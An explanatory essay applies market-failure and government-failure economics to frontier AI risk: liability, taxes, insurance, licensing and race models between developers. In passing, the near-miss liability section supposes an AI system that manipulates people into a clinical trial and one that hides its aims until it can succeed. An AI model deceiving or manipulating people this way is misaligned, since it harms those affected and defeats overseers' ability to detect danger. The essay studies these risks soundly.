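# Market failure and government failure as guides to who should hold frontier AI risk

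## What do market failure and government failure mean, and what is there to hold?

In economics, a market failure occurs when private parties pursuing their own interests leave society worse off than it could be. A government failure occurs when public action leaves society worse off than an available alternative would, because of the incentives or ignorance of those who take it. The two ideas lead to opposite concerns about who should control the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Economists who reason from market failure expect competing companies to take too little care, because most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Economists who reason from government failure doubt that a state would do better, since politicians and officials have their own reasons to neglect a risk, regulate badly or serve the industry they oversee.

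### Frontier AI and its catastrophic risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that run on them. Anderljung and Korinek's *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) traces the term to a white paper they wrote with others in July 2023, which used it for models that might be capable enough to severely threaten public safety. The frontier moves, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field, while other American companies, such as Meta and Microsoft, and Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are also building frontier models.

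Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or worse. One route to it is misuse, where someone uses a model for a biological attack or a cyberattack. Another is loss of control, which ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes as a hypothetical case in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which had more than 100 contributing experts, reviews both dangers.

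Another risk is abuse of concentrated power, where whoever controls the best systems uses them against rivals or the public. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the Trump administration, gives a small-scale hypothetical in which a government secretly gives its own party early access to the newest models before an election and denies it to the other side. Careful engineering lowers the risk of misuse and of losing control, but it does not protect against a president or chief executive who intends to abuse a system that works perfectly. A transfer of control that reduces one danger can therefore increase another.

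### Market failure

The standard case of market failure is the externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who took no part in it. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou analysed the gap between what an activity costs the person doing it and what it costs society, and proposed taxes and subsidies to close it.

Aircraft noise is an everyday example, which Wolf (1978) uses in *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"*. Suppose a night flight earns an airline $10,000 and wakes 5,000 households, each of which would pay $3 for a quiet night. The flight does $15,000 of harm, but the airline flies it anyway because it bears none of that cost. Both sides would be better off if the households paid the airline $12,000 to cancel the flight, but 5,000 households cannot easily find one another, agree on shares and collect the money. A $15,000 tax on the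 flight would make the airline internalise the noise, which means bearing the costs its decision puts on others, or acting as if it did.

Wolf gives the general condition. Output is at the right level when

*mc* = *v*₁ + (*v*₂ + *v*₃ + … + *v*ₖ)

Here *mc* is the cost of producing one more unit and *v*₁ is what the buyer will pay for it. The terms in brackets are what the unit is worth to everyone else, and they are negative where it does harm. Buyer and seller consider only *mc* and *v*₁, so output is too high when the bracketed total is negative and too low when it is positive.

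A public good is the limiting case, in which *v*₁ falls to zero and all the value is in the bracket. National defence protects people whether or not they pay for it, so each person has a reason to free-ride, that is, to leave the paying to others. The political scientist Michael Munger, in a 2026 introduction to public choice for Econlib, borrows an illustration from David Hume, in which two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

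The danger that a frontier AI model creates for outsiders is an externality, and protection from a worldwide catastrophe is a public good, since everyone benefits whether or not they helped to pay for it. Definitions of market failure vary somewhat. A policy-analysis textbook quoted in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* also counts an unfair distribution of goods, while most economists, by Wolf's account, use the term only for inefficiency, meaning that someone could gain without anyone else losing. The narrower definition is enough here, because a catastrophe that modest precautions would have prevented is inefficient.

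### Government failure

James Buchanan, who won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics, thought that his colleagues were too quick to conclude that problems like aircraft noise call for a regulator. In *Politics Without Romance*, Buchanan (2003) recalled that welfare economists of the mid-twentieth century compared real markets with an ideal and presumed that the political correction would work perfectly. Public choice theory, which began as a reply to them, treats voters, politicians and officials as people who pursue their own aims under political rules. Munger writes in the Econlib essay that, on this approach, a sentence like "The government decided to raise taxes" explains nothing until one knows who introduced the bill, who voted for it and why.

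In 1959 Gordon Tullock, Buchanan's collaborator, gave an everyday example in which farmers vote on repairs to their local roads at the whole community's expense. Some invented numbers show how it works. A hundred farmers each live on their own road. A repair costs $1,000 but is worth only $700 to the farmer who lives there, so no farmer would or should pay for one alone. But 51 farmers can vote to repair their own roads and split the $51,000 bill among all hundred. Each of the 51 then pays $510 for a repair worth $700, while the other 49 pay $510 each and get nothing. The community spends $51,000 for $35,700 of benefit, so it would have done better to leave repairs to the individual farmers.

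Buchanan and Tullock concluded from this, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), that majorities can safely settle everyday matters as long as people generally agree on the rules that limit what a majority may do. They distinguished ordinary politics, the decisions a legislature makes, from constitutional politics, the choice of the rules under which it makes them. Who should hold frontier AI risk is largely a question about such rules.

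Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, studied agencies rather than voters. An agency is funded by taxes or grants instead of customers' payments, and its product, such as safety or defence, is hard to measure. Its managers still need some standard for allocating pay, promotions and offices, and Wolf calls the goals they use for this "internalities". One of his examples is the US Postal Service, where postmasters' pay once depended on how many employees, branch offices and trucks they had. Internalities bring private benefits into public decisions, whereas externalities leave social costs out of private ones. Wolf's account also includes growing budgets, short political horizons and regulators who come to serve the industry they regulate.

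### Four powers over one risk

Talk of "holding" the risk of frontier AI runs together four powers, which can sit with different bodies:

- deciding whether to build a system and whether to release it
- setting the standard of care, meaning how much testing and protection is enough
- inspecting the system and, if need be, stopping it
- bearing the loss if something goes wrong.

The custodian is whoever has the final say on building, releasing and stopping a frontier AI system. A custodian need not have written the standard of care and may bear little of the loss. American aviation already splits these roles. A manufacturer decides to design an aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve it before it flies, and manufacturers, airlines and their insurers pay much of the cost of a crash. For AI, Anderljung and Korinek treat standards, visibility for regulators, licensing and legal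 liability as separate building blocks, and a government could adopt one without the others.

Who holds the power to stop a release can change quickly. In January 2024 Anderljung and Korinek wrote that if the US Commerce Department learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it was unclear what the government could do. New reporting rules let officials learn about such a model before its release but gave them no purpose-built way to stop it. According to the Center for American Progress, the department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June 2026, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners. On 8 July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

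OpenAI had decided to build the model, and officials had a large say in when the public got it. The standard they applied is hard to know because, as of October, the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the tasks in the June executive order behind that framework, and none of them concerns who would pay for harm.

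Calling loss-bearing a power is a little odd, since most of those who bear the loss have no choice. A legislature can make a company pay, but only up to the value of the company's assets. Victims bear the rest unless taxpayers step in, and no payment makes up for mass death.

### From unregulated companies to a state laboratory

The possible arrangements can be roughly ordered by how much say the state has over building and release. The table shows who would hold each of the four powers in the pure form of each arrangement.

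| Arrangement | Builds and releases | Sets the standard of care | Inspects and stops | Bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated companies | Company | Company | Company | Victims |
| Liability | Company | Courts, case by case | Courts, mostly after the harm | Company up to its assets, then victims |
| Licensing | Company, with a regulator's permission | Regulator | Regulator | Victims, unless liability also applies |
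| Public shareholding | Company, with the state voting its shares | Board, or a separate regulator | Board, or a separate regulator | Investors and taxpayers up to the value of their shares, then victims |
| State laboratory | Government | Government | Government, unless the law creates an independent inspector | Taxpayers and victims |

In 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested a licensing scheme like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines, but the technology industry and some of his colleagues resisted it, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Proposals for public ownership belong in the last two rows of the table. A state laboratory would make the government both builder and inspector, roles that licensing keeps separate. The last column varies least, with victims in every row, so moving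 from private to public control has much less effect on who is harmed than on who makes the decisions.

In practice, countries mix these forms. The United States stands between liability and licensing. Its June executive order asks companies for a voluntary 30-day review and, in the Congressional Research Service's reading, stops short of formal licensing, but the Center for American Progress regards the export controls and the staged launch of GPT-5.6 as effectively licensing. The European Union leaves release decisions to companies but regulates them closely. Makers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission and assess and mitigate systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini 2026).

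China is closer to licensing, but with a different trigger. Its rules require generative AI services to file or register if they can sway public opinion or mobilise people. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It is debatable how close this comes to a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* points out that China's algorithm rules let services file up to ten working days after launch, which suggests that officials first intended simple registration. Compliance Week argues that the filing system now gives Beijing the same control point that Washington has.

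### Theories as lenses

Applying either theory means asking what a person in a given position stands to gain or lose by each choice, and predicting that people in that position will mostly choose accordingly. The prediction can be wrong. Buchanan wrote that people act from many motives, that those in political roles may act to some degree for what they consider the general interest, and that the economic model therefore predicts somewhat less well in politics than in markets. He insisted only that ordinary incentives still matter in politics. Wolf noted a different weakness in the theory of market failure, which is that it usually gives the direction of an error but rarely the size. An economist may be confident that a company will spend too little on safety without knowing whether it will spend half of what it should or a hundredth.

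The concepts of market failure and government failure each apply to both companies and governments. In the Econlib essay, Munger asks for "behavioral symmetry", which means assuming the same mixture of motives in a company and in a ministry, and looking for the difference in the rules that people work under. An AI company that lobbies for a regulation because it will hamper smaller rivals is doing what public choice theory calls rent-seeking, which is spending effort to win favours from the state instead of producing something of value. A president who rushes a model into use for the sake of a national lead creates an externality, because part of the risk falls on foreigners who have no vote in the matter.

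Wolf concluded that theory gives no general answer to whether market failure or government failure is larger, so the evidence has to come from how companies and officials behave. A company that gives up revenue to prevent a harm it would never have to pay for counts against the market-failure prediction. Likewise, an official who accepts political damage now to avert a disaster that would come long after the next election counts against the public choice prediction.

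## Why would an AI company underprice a catastrophe?

Even an AI company with no competitors can have reason to take too little care. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that such a company is worth $1 trillion and has a new model nearly ready. Releasing it now instead of after more testing would earn the company an extra $20 billion but add a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that costs the world $100 trillion.

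Society's expected loss from the early release is 0.1% of $100 trillion, or $100 billion, which is five times what the company would gain. But the company cannot lose more than the $1 trillion it has, so its own expected loss is 0.1% of that, or $1 billion. It expects to come out $19 billion ahead, so it releases the model. The other 99% of the expected loss falls on people who have no say in the decision.

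The company would hold back only if the chance of catastrophe were above 2%, since 2% of $1 trillion is $20 billion. For society the limit is 0.02%, a hundred times lower. The company would also spend too little on safety. A $5 billion testing programme that halved the risk would save society $50 billion in expected losses but save the company only $500 million, so the company would not pay for it.

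Customers may also gain more from an early release than they pay for it. If that extra benefit exceeded $80 billion, releasing early would be the right choice for society. The company would be right only by luck, because it counts neither that benefit nor most of the expected loss.

### The judgment-proof problem

The usual legal answer to such a gap is to make companies pay for the harm they do. This fails when a company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone who has $30,000 but might become liable for $100,000, and so treats the accident as a $30,000 loss. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. It may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on running it safely.

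In a simplified version of Shavell's model, *x* is what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, *h* is the harm and *y* is the company's assets. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

but a company whose assets are smaller than the harm minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*

In the example, an extra dollar of care is worth spending for society if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 100 trillion, but for the company only if it lowers the probability by at least one in a trillion. Once the harm exceeds the company's assets, the company loses no more as the harm grows, so it has the same financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster as a $100 trillion one.

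Limited liability keeps *y* low. Shareholders can lose what they invested, but victims cannot normally claim the shareholders' homes and savings. Shavell suggests extending liability to shareholders or parent companies, which helps to the extent that they have other assets and some control over the company.

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could. Several start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from nervous investors. Trout used valuations from early 2025, which are now well out of date, and concluded that companies' inability to pay damages in full (judgment-proofness) was not the industry's most serious distortion. That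 may be right for a $20 billion bill, but no company could pay for a $100 trillion catastrophe.

Human extinction would leave no court to award damages and nobody to collect them. The company would lose its $1 trillion under any liability law, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it no extra reason to be careful. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible.

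### What is it worth to reduce the risk?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) estimates what people should be willing to pay to make extinction less likely. It starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. For example, if people will pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the value is $10 million, about the figure US agencies use. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head, and the $100 trillion loss in the worked example is equivalent to ten million deaths.

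How much to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones expresses the best level of spending as

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. *η* is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *V*, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so it would be worth spending nearly 2% of GDP.

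Jones's full model gives higher figures. In its baseline case, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time puts the best level of spending anywhere from 5.9% of GDP, if only a fifth of the risk is removable, to 29.5%, if people also value one future generation as large as the present one. For comparison, Jones puts the economic activity that Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic at about 4% of GDP.

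These results depend heavily on guesses about how well safety spending works. Jones ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of them. It is also zero if the baseline risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, because safety is so expensive in the model. The worked example also has a 0.1% risk, but there society can avoid it by giving up just $20 billion.

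The model describes a representative person who both pays for safety and benefits from it, but an AI company that pays for safety gets only a small part of the benefit. Jones calls the externalities of AI companies' actions "huge" and thinks the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

### Taxing the risk

A Pigouvian tax, like the noise tax on the night flight, would charge the company for the expected harm to others. In the example, a $100 billion tax on the early release would make the company wait. If testing could cut the risk to 0.01%, the tax would fall to $10 billion, and the company would be willing to spend up to about $10 billion on that testing to be able to release the model. The tax also largely avoids the judgment-proof problem, because the government collects $100 billion from a solvent company beforehand instead of seeking $100 trillion from a bankrupt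 one afterwards.

But someone has to estimate the risk. If officials put it at 0.01% when it is really 0.1%, they will charge $10 billion, and the company will release the model without accounting for about 90% of the expected loss. Faivre and Cen (2026) list catastrophic risk among AI's externalities in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, but stress that a tax needs something measurable to apply to. Officials can't meter the probability of a catastrophe the way utilities meter a data centre's electricity and water.

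Taxing something easier to measure gives a weaker incentive. Jones raises the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. The tax would discourage companies from building so much AI, but a careless company would pay the same per chip as a careful one. Most of the proposals Faivre and Cen describe have other aims. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax tied to data centres' electricity use. Neither tax rewards a company for delaying a dangerous release. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies could move to countries with lower taxes or use political influence to weaken the tax. Still, they see a practical advantage in the United States, where Congress can pass tax legislation with a simple majority.

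### Liability for near misses

Under ordinary American negligence law, victims would have to show that an AI company failed to take a reasonable precaution. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares this to a car accident, where the court asks whether the driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the danger. A company that had done all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if it knew the tests were inadequate. Weil would therefore apply strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The law already applies it to people who use dynamite or keep tigers.

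Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence. A company that takes proper care escapes liability entirely under negligence, but under strict liability care only reduces its chance of having to pay. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, if their insurance costs rise by more than the extra safety is worth.

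Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses so that liability covers harms too large for any company to pay for. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. A more capable system with the same tendency might do far greater harm. Weil would charge the company for that larger risk as well as for the patients' injuries, while the company still has money and the courts still function.

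The scheme depends on how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. The table applies Weil's reasoning to the worked example, assuming a court can collect at most the company's $1 trillion for each near miss.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Damages needed for each near miss | Damages the company can pay | Share of the expected loss charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1 trillion | 10% |
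| 100 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 100% |
| 1,000 | $100 billion | $100 billion | 100% |

With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the company expects to pay about $10 billion in punitive damages and still releases the model to earn $20 billion. An AI system that hid its aims until it could succeed might produce no near misses. A company might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this problem in the discussion under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, which summarizes his proposal. He would set high damages only where measures to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

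Courts would have to estimate that risk, much as tax officials would. The law would also have to change, because punitive damages currently require malicious or reckless conduct and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes.

### Compulsory insurance

Another approach is to require companies to insure against the harm they could do. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000.

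Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. If it can, a customer who lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves $500 in premiums, compared with only $100 saved by the same effort without insurance. If it can't, the premium stays the same however careful the customer is, and the customer has less reason to be careful than without insurance. In an example from Shavell's earlier paper, a utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover might skip safety inspections it would have paid for if its own money had been at stake.

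Insurance also depends on liability law. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) criticise the suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. A company that does not have to pay for harm to others has little reason to insure against it.

The most serious limit on insurance is the size of the industry. A $20 billion policy would cover 0.02% of a $100 trillion loss. At a 0.1% risk, its fair premium would be $20 million, far too little to deter a release worth $20 billion. Trout puts the surplus capital of all US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. Even if all of it backed one AI company, about 99% of the loss would be uninsured and so left out of the company's decision.

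For now, many insurers are avoiding AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April news report that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think cover in the billions is possible by 2030. For catastrophes, they suggest special arrangements such as government backstops or a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers.

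Insurers might still be useful as inspectors. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated one every 20,000. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that a mutual would have good reason to study the dangers and insist on safeguards. This seems plausible for disasters the mutual could pay for, but it would have no more money at stake in a $100 trillion catastrophe than in one just large enough to bankrupt it.

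### Would founders protect themselves?

An AI company's founders would die in an extinction too, but a rough calculation from Jones's figures suggests that this would do little to deter them from an early release. He values an average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. For a founder who spends $100 million a year, that comes to $18 billion, and a 0.1% risk of losing it costs $18 million. If the founder owns a tenth of the company, the early release brings a gain of $2 billion and an expected loss of $100 million on the shares. The founder would hold back only if they valued their own life at about $1.9 trillion or more.

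This may underestimate the founder's caution. Another $2 billion makes little difference to someone who already has $100 billion, and such a person might refuse to take even a small risk of death to get it. However, a founder might hope that AI will cure diseases and extend their own life. Jones reports from earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers mortality, so a selfish founder may have reason to hurry. Founders may also underestimate the danger because young organisations tend to neglect unlikely disasters, as Trout notes.

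Even a cautious founder who thinks only of self-preservation counts just one life out of eight billion. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $80,000 trillion. The founder's life and the whole company make up about 0.001% of that, and the founder ignores the rest of the loss. If a catastrophe killed ten million people at random, the founder would have only a 1 in 800 chance of dying, and about 99% of the $100 trillion loss would still fall on others.

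### Could the public pay the company to wait?

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can solve such problems themselves if their rights are clear and bargaining costs little. In the worked example, the early release costs each of the world's eight billion people an expected $12.50. If everyone paid the company $3 to wait, it would receive $24 billion, more than the $19 billion it expects to gain from releasing the model, and everyone would be better off.

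Coase himself stressed that bargaining is often too expensive. If 5,000 households cannot easily organise a payment to an airline, eight billion people have practically no chance of organising one to an AI company, and each could free-ride. If the company had to buy the public's permission, any one person could refuse or demand a fortune. Paying companies to hold back would also encourage others to build dangerous models in the hope of being paid too.

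Bargaining works better when the harm falls on a company's own customers, who can demand guarantees or go without the product. Trout finds much less evidence that AI companies neglect such accidents. But even if an eighth of the world's people were customers and all of them bargained perfectly, seven-eighths of the loss from a worldwide catastrophe would still fall on people who weren't customers.

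People who are not yet born cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue, as the Australian minister Andrew Leigh points out in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). If their lives count, almost all of the loss from extinction falls on people who could never bargain over the risk. A government could negotiate for its living citizens and give some weight to later generations, but politicians and officials would then decide how much the risk matters.

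## Does competition between companies make the underpricing worse?

A company with a rival has an extra reason to release a model early, because the rival may otherwise release one first. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI, in which each team can improve its chances by skimping on safety. In this model, more teams or more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

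Surprisingly, the danger in the model also grows as teams learn more about one another. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that information can raise or lower the danger. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, while teams that discover they are close cut corners to win. It also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance gives a large advantage.

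### Speed, safety and the number of companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

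Above a certain number of companies, they race even though each expects to lose from AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that the winner gains $1 trillion if all goes well, but there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs every company the $1 trillion it is already worth. With two equal companies, each expects to gain $450 billion from the prize and lose $100 billion from the risk. With ten, each expects to gain only $90 billion and still lose $100 billion. A company that dropped out would face the same $100 billion expected loss with no chance of the prize, so it stays in. Each company breaks even when there are nine of them, or four if competition raises the risk to 20%.

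Giving every company more chips or money always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of companies is below or above the same critical number. This is probably because a company with few rivals expects to benefit from AGI and will spend some of the new money on protecting that benefit, whereas a company with many rivals can gain only by winning. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The article also mentions a cautious public developer as an option.

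The effect of adding competitors depends on the model, however. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. In that model, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes everybody less reckless. Both models favour one company over two, but they differ on whether five are safer than ten.

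### Why companies might ignore a shared catastrophe

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a race can make the size of a catastrophe irrelevant. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the algebra also applies to two companies.

Let *V* be the value of AGI if it is safe, *π* the probability that it is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each company. *S* is the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. The company that deploys first can expect

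*L* = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

and the company that follows can expect

*F* = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Each company wants to deploy as soon as *L* is greater than *F*. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, because a catastrophe harms both companies whoever causes it. It therefore cancels out, and a company deploys when

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

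Suppose AGI costs $90 billion to deploy and has a 90% chance of being safe. A catastrophe would cost each company $1 trillion, and a company that lets its rival deploy first earns nothing. Each company will deploy once AGI is worth $100 billion. If it is worth $150 billion, a company that deploys expects to lose $55 billion, but it deploys anyway because it would expect to lose $100 billion if its rival deployed instead.

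Two competing companies would deploy AGI once it was worth $100 billion. Deployment doesn't pay in its own right until AGI is worth $211 billion, and two companies deciding together would wait until it was worth $322 billion. Tan calls the range between $100 billion and $211 billion the "suicide region". If a catastrophe cost each company $2 trillion instead, the top of that range would rise to $322 billion, but the companies would still deploy at $100 billion. Tan concludes that even a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that convinced everyone of the danger, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules.

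One such rule is a penalty for deploying a system that proves unsafe, which does not cancel out because only the deploying company pays it. Tan shows that, when the winner takes everything, a penalty of 2*D* makes a company wait as long as the two would if they decided together. In the example that is $2 trillion, twice what the company is worth. A $200 billion penalty would only raise the point of deployment from $100 billion to $122 billion. Because nobody could collect after a global catastrophe, Tan would make companies hand over the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate.

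The figure of 2*D* includes only the two competitors' losses. If the catastrophe cost the world $100 trillion, a $2 trillion penalty would leave out 98% of the harm.

The other remedy is to share the prize. Tan suggests a windfall clause, which is an advance agreement to divide the profits of AGI. Companies will wait as long as they would if they decided together when the follower's share is at least

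*S*\* = (1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)

This comes to about 34% in the example. With an equal split, neither company gains anything by being first.

### When a larger danger stops the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development, where acceleration by either endangers both. The same model can describe two companies.

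Suppose two companies are racing, and the winner gets $1 trillion and the loser $200 billion. If both are careful or both hurry, each has an even chance of winning, but a company that hurries against a careful rival wins 80% of the time. If either hurries, there is some chance of a catastrophe that costs each company $1 trillion. The table shows one company's expected payoff in billions of dollars.

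| Chance of catastrophe if either hurries | Company's choice | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Be careful | 600 | 260 |
| 10% | Hurry | 740 | 500 |
| 30% | Be careful | 600 | 60 |
| 30% | Hurry | 540 | 300 |

When the risk is 10%, each company does better by hurrying, no matter what its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies hurry and expect $500 billion, although both would expect $600 billion if they were both careful. When the risk is 30%, a company still does better by hurrying if its rival hurries, but it now does better by being careful if its rival is careful. This is a coordination game, in which both companies will be careful if each trusts the other to be.

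The switch depends on whether

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Here *A* and *B* are the winner's and loser's payoffs, *x* is a careful company's chance of beating one that hurries, and *c* is the expected loss from the danger. The left-hand side is $240 billion, so the dilemma lasts until the risk reaches 24%. In the earlier example, the company without competitors would have stopped at 2%, because releasing early earned it only $20 billion. Competition increases each company's reward for hurrying, but in the table the extra $240 billion comes entirely from the rival, so society gains nothing.

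The table also helps to explain why Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues. Tan assumes that the rival will hurry. The company then faces the same danger whatever it does, so the danger doesn't affect its choice. If the rival is careful, however, the company creates the danger by hurrying, and a large enough danger will deter it. Tan similarly describes the RAND model as one in which players choose whether to start a race, and his own as one in which they are already racing. A warning shot could therefore have a large effect if it came while companies still believed that their rivals might hold back.

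Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which companies earn money along the way. Suppose the risk is 10% and there is a 90% chance each year that nobody reaches AGI. By their formula, two careful companies could both remain careful if each earned about $16 billion a year more than it would by hurrying, perhaps because customers preferred reliable products. Companies can also threaten to hurry permanently if a rival hurries once.

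Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the leading company is ahead of it. A company's own progress at top speed raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's lowers them at rate *β*. In the simplest version, being ahead of safety brings a constant risk *h*. Keeping pace with safety is then a stable outcome if

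*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

and constant racing is stable if

*h* ≤ (1 − *g*)*α*

For example, let *α* be 20% a year, *β* 15% and *g* one half. Companies will race if the risk is below 2.5% a year. Between 2.5% and 10%, they may settle into either racing or restraint. Above 10%, they won't race constantly, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did. Slowing helps here because the danger depends on the leader, whereas in Tan's model the rival would deploy instead.

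Secrecy makes restraint harder. When the risk is moderate, a company that hides its progress until deployment can build up a lead before its rival responds. If the rival's response is delayed too long, restraint breaks down. Transparency is therefore more useful in this model than in the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

These races would stop only at a level of danger far too high for the public. The companies in the table keep hurrying until the risk reaches 24%, while society's limit for the early release in the earlier example was 0.02%. Fudenberg and Koh also count only the companies' lost profits, though they note that restraint would be easier if companies cared about other people's losses too.

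### How much of the haste comes from competition?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the effect of competing for the prize from the effect of each company ignoring the harm to the others. It models three companies moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a common limit on research that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

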